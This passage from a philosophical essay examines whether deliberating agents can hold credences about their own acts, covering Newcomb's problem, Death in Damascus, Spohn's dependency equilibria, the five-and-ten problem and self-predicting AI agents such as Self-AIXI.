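Suppose you have watched the predictor prepare boxes for hundreds of people, and three in ten contained the million. If you then set your credence that your box contains the million at 0.3, your credence that you will take one box must be 0.29 / 0.98, or about 0.296. The arithmetic is the same as in the taxi and train example, so the strong version of the thesis also rules out a credence about the million.

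Rabinowicz points out that conditional credences can have the same effect without any unconditional credence to start from. Suppose someone tells you that the predictor is "99 per cent accurate", and you apply that figure both to the million given your choice and to your choice given the million. Your credence in the million is then 0.99 if you take one box and 0.01 if you take both. Your credence that you take one box is 0.99 if the million is there and 0.01 if it isn't. Holding all four credences requires a credence of ½ in the million and ½ in taking one box. A deliberator who wants to avoid act probabilities can therefore hold the first two, which the evidential formula uses, but not all four.

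Levi's criticism of Newcomb's problem depends on this difference in direction. He takes the predictor's reliability to be the chance of an act given a prediction, whereas the evidential formula uses the chance of a prediction given an act. Converting one into the other requires knowing how likely each prediction is. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people predicted to take one box do so, and that 1 per cent of those predicted to take both take only one. If the predictor expects half of all people to take one box, a person who does so has a 99 per cent chance of finding the million. If the predictor expects only one person in a hundred to take one box, that chance falls to 50 per cent, and taking one box is worth 500,000 instead of 990,000. But a credence about the prediction, combined with the predictor's reliability, implies a credence about your own act. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem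 is not a proper decision problem, and so is not a case in which causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals.

Levi is right about the inference, but we can describe the predictor's record in a way that avoids it. If 99 of every 100 people who took one box found the million, and only one of every 100 who took both did, you can use those figures without a view about which group you will join. The version of the problem at the start of this section describes the record this way, so Levi's argument doesn't apply to it.

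### Does causal decision theory require self-prediction?

Levi thinks the crowding-out thesis also counts against causal decision theory. Some defenders of causal decision theory say the two are compatible. Levi replies that they must then explain how their theory's recommendations ever differ from those of Savage's theory, which has no act probabilities, and he asks "why all the fuss?" if they never do.

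Joyce answered in *Levi on causal decision theory* that nothing in the theory forces agents to predict their own acts. He is right about Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*, so you don't need a credence about the million. Causal decision theorists can also answer Levi's question about Savage. As Levi describes Savage's theory, the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, and the contents of the opaque box are not. Causal decision theorists require only that the acts do not influence the states, so they can use the contents of the box as states.

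But Newcomb's problem is unusually easy for a causal reasoner, because taking both boxes is better in every state. When each act is better in some states, the agent needs a value for P(*K*). If she also believes that the state tends to match her act, that value implies a probability for her act. Joyce is therefore right about the formula, but Levi's worry remains for such decisions.

Spohn and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoid the implication in the same way. When you deliberate, you ignore whatever might cause your act and treat the act as something you set yourself. Suppose temperament influences both what people choose and what the predictor expects of them, and 30 per cent of people have a temperament that leads the predictor to expect one box. An observer would use both influences, but you use only the influence on the predictor, so your credence in the million is 0.3 whichever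 act you consider. The equation then becomes P(million) = 0.3 × P(one box) + 0.3 × (1 − P(one box)), which is true for every value of P(one box) and so doesn't imply a probability for your act.

This means setting aside evidence that links your act to the prediction, and one can ask what justifies this. Jeffrey later argued that Newcomb problems are not really decisions, because people who knew of such strong correlations could not see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replied that making up your mind gives you evidence about your own act that can outweigh any earlier correlation. Joyce's causal formula leaves out beliefs about one's own acts, but his defence of Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision relies on them.

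### Death in Damascus

Some causal decision theorists use act probabilities deliberately, because of cases like Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. You must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting for you in one of them. You believe that Death has predicted your choice and is waiting in the city you will choose. Escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0.

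Let *p* be your credence that you will go to Damascus. Because you expect Death's location to match your choice, *p* is also your credence that Death is in Damascus. Going to Damascus lets you escape only if Death is in Aleppo, so its causal value is 10(1 − *p*). The causal value of going to Aleppo is 10*p*. If you are 80 per cent confident that you will go to Damascus, Damascus is worth 2 and Aleppo is worth 8. But as you become more confident that you will go to Aleppo, *p* falls, and once it is below ½ Damascus has the higher causal value. The two values are equal only at *p* = ½, where each is 5.

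An evidential reasoner doesn't need *p* here. Given that you go to either city, you expect to meet Death there, so both acts are worth 0. A causal reasoner, however, can't compare the cities without a credence that amounts to an act probability. One might have expected the reverse from Jeffrey's theory and the ratio definition.

Joyce uses a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms published in 1990. At each stage, you have credences about your acts and a causal value for each act. The average of these values, weighted by the act probabilities, is the value of the status quo. You then become more confident of acts worth more than the status quo and less confident of those worth less. In one version of the rule, you multiply each act's probability by its value and divide by the value of the status quo. With *p* = 0.8, the status quo is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, and the new probability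 of Damascus is 0.8 × 2 / 3.2 = 0.5. In this example, the rule takes you to ½ in one step from any starting point except certainty. If you start out certain of Damascus, the status quo is worth 0 and you would have to divide 0 by 0. So even a theory built on act probabilities can have a use for the weak version of the thesis, which bars certainty.

Joyce argues that you should act on your causal values only once they have stopped changing in this way. By then, you have used everything you know about what your acts would cause, including what you can infer from your own leanings. In Death in Damascus, you may then go to either city.

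The case of the tyrant shows that a theorist also has to decide how act probabilities affect other credences. Shooting and refraining are equally good when your credence that you have the lesion is ½. You can reach that credence in two ways. One is to hold fixed the chance that you have the lesion given each act, at 75 per cent if you shoot and 12.5 per cent if you refrain. Your credence that you will shoot then settles at 0.6. The other is to hold fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, at 70 and 10 per cent, and then it settles at 0.4. Joyce prefers the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first. The choice of method changes how likely you think you are to shoot, but both acts are permissible either way.

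Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the idea that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can foresee regret, because whatever she finds inside, she would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Arntzenius argues that standard evidential decision theory violates a principle of this kind and that standard causal decision theory does not. He still finds both theories unsatisfactory and proposes a new one from which standard game theory follows under certain conditions.

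In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) describes Arntzenius's proposal as a process of deliberation that ends in a "mixed" decision. Plommer objects that the proposal calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach, in which being torn between two acts is different from deciding to toss a coin. Joyce points out that a coin toss wouldn't help in the tyrant case. Tossing gives you no evidence about the lesion, so its value lies between the values of shooting and refraining, and one of them will look better than tossing.

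Spohn's objection that decision theory doesn't describe the process of deliberating has little force against Joyce, who calls the talk of deliberation "a crutch" and says that only the final balance matters. A better reply is that an agent without act probabilities loses nothing in Death in Damascus, since Joyce allows her to go to either city. But if she could also get a guaranteed payoff of 4 by bribing Death, she should refuse, because each city is worth 5 at the balance point. A causal reasoner with no credence about where Death is can't calculate a value for either city to compare with the 4.

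### Spohn's case for taking one box

Spohn, who has defended causal decision theory since 1976, now argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. For decades he thought that one should take both. People who take both usually end up with $1,000, while people who take one usually end up with a million. Two-boxers' standard excuse is that the predictor rewards irrationality, which Spohn came to find self-pitying.

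Spohn's argument builds on work by Ellery Eells. If neither your act nor the prediction causes the other, something else must cause both. Eells thought that this common cause could affect your act only through your beliefs and desires. Since you know what those are, he argued, you learn nothing more about the prediction from your act, and you should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the common cause is your decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that lead to your act. Your resolve to take one box then causes both your act and the prediction.

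Spohn compares this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to. Spohn answers that you can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider. The decision causes both the reward and the drinking, and the money is worth the illness.

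To represent such cases, Spohn uses two models. The larger, "reflexive" model includes the decision situation and gives probabilities to everything, including the act. In this model, you are certain which decision situation you are in and that you will choose rationally, so if only one act is best, its probability is 1. Spohn then removes the decision situation and the act probabilities to get the smaller model. There, the prediction still depends on the act because the two have a common cause, and taking one box is best. Spohn argues that the smaller model contains everything relevant to the decision, so he can keep act probabilities out of it. But he can no longer say that a deliberating agent has none, and the reflexive model even allows the certainty about one's act that the weak version of the thesis forbids.

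The argument is more convincing for the toxin puzzle than for Newcomb's problem. The scientist asks for an early decision, whereas people in Newcomb's problem seem to start deliberating after the predictor has finished. Spohn has to suppose that you were committed to taking one box all along and only discover this when you think about it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Someone without such a commitment who is still undecided in front of the boxes can't influence the prediction by forming one, so the usual causal argument for taking both still holds for them.

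### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, applies a similar idea to games. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Spohn lets the players' acts be correlated. He starts with a probability for each combination of acts and uses these to calculate the probability of each player's acts given the other's. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every act with a positive probability has the highest expected utility of that player's options, given what each act indicates about the other player.

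Suppose that in Ann and Bea's prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 1/8. If Ann cooperates, Bea cooperates with probability ¾, so cooperating is worth ¾ × 2 = 1.5 to Ann. If Ann defects, Bea cooperates with probability ¼, so defecting is worth ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5. The same is true for Bea, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

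Certain mutual cooperation is another, but it raises the problem from the two-state model. If Ann never defects, the probability that Bea would defect given that Ann does can't be calculated as a ratio. Spohn approaches certainty through a series of cases in which every outcome has some positive probability. Suppose that these probabilities make Bea very likely to defect if Ann does. As the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, the value of cooperating approaches 2 and the value of defecting approaches 1. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also gives a definition that takes conditional probabilities as basic, so that they exist even when the act they are conditional on has probability 0.

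These equilibria contain probabilities for Ann's acts, but Spohn interprets them as other people's beliefs about her. Ann needs only the conditional credences of ¾ and ¼. She must not also adopt the overall probability of ½ that Bea cooperates, because the three together would imply a credence of ½ in her own cooperation.

Spohn and colleagues argue that the correlation between the players' acts can come from a common cause, in reply to the possible objection that each act seems to influence the other. The two criminals in the original story had a long career together, so they had plenty of time to form linked expectations before the police separated them. But every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including mutual defection. The theory therefore allows Ann and Bea to cooperate if each takes her own choice as a strong enough sign of the other's, but it doesn't settle whether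 they should take it that way.

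## Can an agent that predicts itself still choose?

In a later paper, *Free Will: A Rational Illusion*, Gilboa turned his restriction on beliefs at the moment of choice into a claim about free will. List (2024) quotes the main argument in *Decision theory presupposes free will*. Gilboa thinks rationality requires you to consider possible worlds that differ in what you choose, and to notice obvious regularities, including those in your own behaviour. You need to know how fast you can run and whether you keep your New Year's resolutions, and what you learn about yourself helps you predict other people. But once you have learned enough, you often know which option you will take, and then you have to treat as possible some worlds "that we know are impossible". Gilboa concludes that free will is an illusion that requires us to suspend knowledge about ourselves, and that we can't choose rationally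 without this illusion.

Only the person choosing has to suspend knowledge of what they will choose. In the textbook chapter *Free Will and Determinism*, Gilboa (2013) points out that we can safely predict that a $100 bill won't lie on the pavement for five days, whether or not passers-by have free will.

List, a philosopher, replies that free will doesn't require unpredictability. He doesn't drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him can predict what he will order in a bar. He could still order a beer, though that would be irrational given his preferences. Decision theory depends on this distinction between irrational and impossible options, because it picks out the rational options from a larger set of possible ones. If the option you end up taking were the only possible one, advising you to take another would mean advising you to do something you can't. List adds that we have provisional reason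 to believe in whatever our best explanations require. Physicists believe in gravity for this reason, and he thinks we should believe in free will for the same reason.

List's distinction removes Gilboa's contradiction. You can know that you won't jump out of the window and also know that you could. But even if List is right about free will, comparing jumping with staying inside requires a view about what would happen if you jumped. Knowing that you could jump doesn't give you that view.

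### Doing the opposite of a prediction

Gilboa's chooser can set a prediction aside, whereas the philosopher Amanda Askell describes someone who reacts to it in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). She starts from Spohn and Levi's dispute with Joyce and Hájek, and proposes instead that if agents choose freely, we can't always predict what they will do, even if we know everything about them and they never choose at random.

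In Askell's example, a machine predicts people's acts with 99 per cent accuracy. Bob is a rebel. If he hears that he is at least 50 per cent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if he hears a lower figure, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see the prediction. Once he sees it, either the prediction is wrong or he fails to rebel. Askell compares this with the proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). She also considers a Bob who predicts his own acts. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, he can never rebel against it.

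Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw a similar conclusion in *Embedded Agency* about an agent that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. A predictor can't tell this agent its prediction and still be accurate. If an agent instead does whatever it is told it will do, the predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to reveal.

Bob's case supports a limit on prediction, but not the crowding-out thesis. Bob can have an accurate credence about his act if he doesn't react to that credence, and most people choosing a drink don't react to their own forecasts. The difficulty also depends on how abruptly Bob's choice changes with the forecast. If he tossed a fair coin whenever he heard exactly 50 per cent, the machine could announce 50 per cent and be right.

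### The five-and-ten problem

An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant contrast it with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through a controller. There is no such clear boundary between an embedded agent and its environment. The agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts and can reason about itself.

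An agent can sometimes work out its own output. Suppose the agent is a program that knows its own code and inputs, and the code involves no randomness. Its output is then a mathematical fact. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner would be certain of its act before choosing it. Real programs can't work out every logical truth, but they may still be able to work out their own output.

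Demski and Garrabrant show how a simple choice can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. The agent also knows the code of its environment, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes.

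One would expect the agent to take $10. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent will find the proof.
2. According to P, $5 pays more, so the agent's code makes it take $5.
3. The environment then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is also true.
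5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by going through steps 1 to 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
7. The agent therefore proves P and takes $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Its mistake is to use the "if … then" of formal logic to judge what would happen if it took $10. Because it takes $5, it never sees the larger payment it is missing, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

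*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that a sentence can be provable without this particular agent finding the proof. Demski and Garrabrant assume the agent searches long enough to find it, though a rigorous version needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The post also objects that the agent is built to look for one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default and having a proof trigger the $5. They also consider an agent that searches for any proof about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever option the proof favours. This agent takes $10 in the simple environment because the correct proof is very short. But if the environment's code is harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

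### Certainty and smaller probabilities

The problem also arises with credences. If the agent is certain that it won't take $10, its credence that it gets any particular amount given that it takes $10 is 0/0, and so undefined, as in Gilboa's two-state model. This parallel is an interpretation, since Demski and Garrabrant don't build on the work of Gilboa, Spohn or Levi.

Having the agent always leave some room for doubt does not always solve this problem, as an example from Demski and Garrabrant shows. An agent almost always takes the left path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. It therefore expects the right path to be terrible, so it goes left.

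The same idea applies to the money. Suppose the agent's credence that it will take $10 is 0.001, and it expects to do so only through a fault that would also make it lose the money. It then expects $0 given that it takes $10, and $5 given that it takes $5. The agent therefore still takes $5, even though every conditional credence is defined.

Deleting the act probability of 0.001 wouldn't help, because the agent would still compare $0 with $5. An extreme act probability doesn't cause trouble by itself, either. An agent could be 99.9 per cent confident of taking $5, correctly expect each option to pay its face value, and still take $10. These failures come from what the agent expects from each act, so they don't support the strong thesis.

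They support the weak thesis only for some agents. An agent that calculates conditional credences as ratios must not be certain of its act, because its credences conditional on the other options would then be undefined. An agent whose conditional credences are basic could be certain of taking $10 and still expect $5 from the other option. Spohn's advice to ignore the causes of one's own act would also help on the left path, because the agent would no longer treat going right as a sign of damage. But an agent could drop that inference and still assign probabilities to its acts.

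### Choosing without predicting the choice

A designer can avoid these failures by keeping self-prediction out of the agent's choice. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the acts with the highest expected reward. It has no model of itself, so it can't make false predictions about its own acts. But AIXI isn't computable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that its hypotheses therefore leave out worlds that contain another AIXI.

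Another forum post, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, proposes that the agent imagine one copy of itself for each option, identical to the agent except that it must take that option in this one decision. The agent then looks for a proof that one copy does best. It never has to predict its own choice, and it should take $10. But if it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, forcing the copy to defect doesn't change what the twin does, because the twin still runs the original code. The design would therefore favour defecting, as causal decision theory does.

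### Trying every act

Another approach makes the agent sometimes take each option, so that it learns what each leads to. Garrabrant studied this using logical inductors, which he and colleagues had introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what a program will output, before anyone has settled them. It works like a market in which programs trade bets on the sentences. The paper proves that one can build such a market so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, and that its probabilities converge. A logical inductor only makes predictions, so an agent that uses one also needs a rule for choosing.

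Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10. The agent uses market prices to estimate what it would receive if it took each amount, and takes the one with the higher expected payoff. This agent can take $5 every time. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking $10 pays badly. The agent sees the low price and takes $5. The market then cancels the bet, which counts only if the agent takes $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

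Garrabrant's remedy is to make the agent take each option at random with a small probability. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes $10, and the agent learns to take $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. A reader asked whether it would be enough for the market to give each act some minimum probability. The answer was no, because that would make the conditional credence well defined, but a mistaken credence is corrected only if the agent sometimes takes $10 and the trader loses money.

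This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure it will perform an act does something else. The rule resembles Bob's rebelliousness, which made him unpredictable to the machine. It stops the agent from becoming certain of its own act, as the weak thesis requires.

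An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but the interviewer would never hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem with the same difficulty. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. Whenever the agent explores, the prediction stays the same and taking $10 pays more. The agent therefore learns to take $10 almost every time and misses the larger reward. In effect, exploration trains it to reason causally, even if its designer intended it to use a different decision theory.

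### Learning to predict oneself

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that constantly predicts its own acts. It learns a model of its environment and a separate model of its own behaviour. For each act it could take now, it estimates the total reward it would get if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, and it takes the act with the highest estimate.

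The self-model therefore predicts the agent's later acts, while the present act remains open to choice. Gilboa made the same distinction when he let today's agent predict what tomorrow's will do, although Self-AIXI's designers didn't take the idea from him and were trying to avoid planning that needs a lot of computation. The self-model also gives a probability for the present act, which the agent ignores when choosing. Levi would call that probability a useless epiphenomenon. But one step earlier, the agent needed a probability for the same act to predict the results of the options it had then. A designer who deleted the self-model at each moment of choice would have to restore it immediately afterwards.

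Catt and colleagues presented a proof that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found gaps in the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The proof assumes that the agent's actual behaviour is among the hypotheses in its self-model, but that behaviour depends on the self-model, so it isn't obvious that any set of hypotheses can include it. The proof also requires a technical condition about situations the agent's own behaviour wouldn't lead to, which nobody had shown to hold.

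Wyeth and colleagues closed the first gap with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the same device. It avoids Bob's paradox by answering at random in borderline cases, much as Bob could toss a coin at 50 per cent. Wyeth and colleagues proved that, with such an oracle, a version of Self-AIXI can have consistent beliefs about its own behaviour. An ordinary program can approximate the answers of some of these oracles, though it can't tell how close its approximation is.

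*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the technical condition by making Self-AIXI explore, so that it acts at random with a small probability and otherwise takes the act it estimates to be best. Kim and Lee proved that, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible. The margin depends on how often the agent explores. The proof still assumes that the agent's hypotheses include both its true environment and its own behaviour.

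Kim and Lee also designed an agent called AIQI, which directly predicts how much reward will follow each act it could take now, given how it will go on to behave. It does this without separate models of itself and its environment. They proved a similar guarantee for it, again using exploration.

Self-AIXI learns about its environment only from what it observes. The agent designed by Meulemans and colleagues also learns about its environment from its own acts. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and it updates its credences in these hypotheses after each act and each observation. If it thinks another player runs similar code, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate, so it can cooperate with that player. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly adopt evidential decision theory, and they cite Spohn's work on dependency equilibria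 as an inspiration for their own theory of equilibrium. They don't use his argument against act probabilities.

Their agent must give every act a positive probability after every possible history, which they call "a grain of uncertainty". This corresponds to the weak thesis, although they require it only so that every conditional credence is defined. One version plans all its future acts and ignores its self-model when choosing. Another looks one step ahead and, like Self-AIXI, uses its self-model to predict its later acts. They proved that the agent's predictions, including those about its own acts, converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe.

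That theorem covers only what the agent does and observes. Suppose the agent starts convinced that taking $10 pays nothing, but gives a small positive probability to taking it. It takes $5 every time, predicts this more and more accurately, and never finds out that it was wrong about the $10. So Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to choosing the best acts given the agents' own beliefs, but need further conditions to show that those acts are best given the facts.
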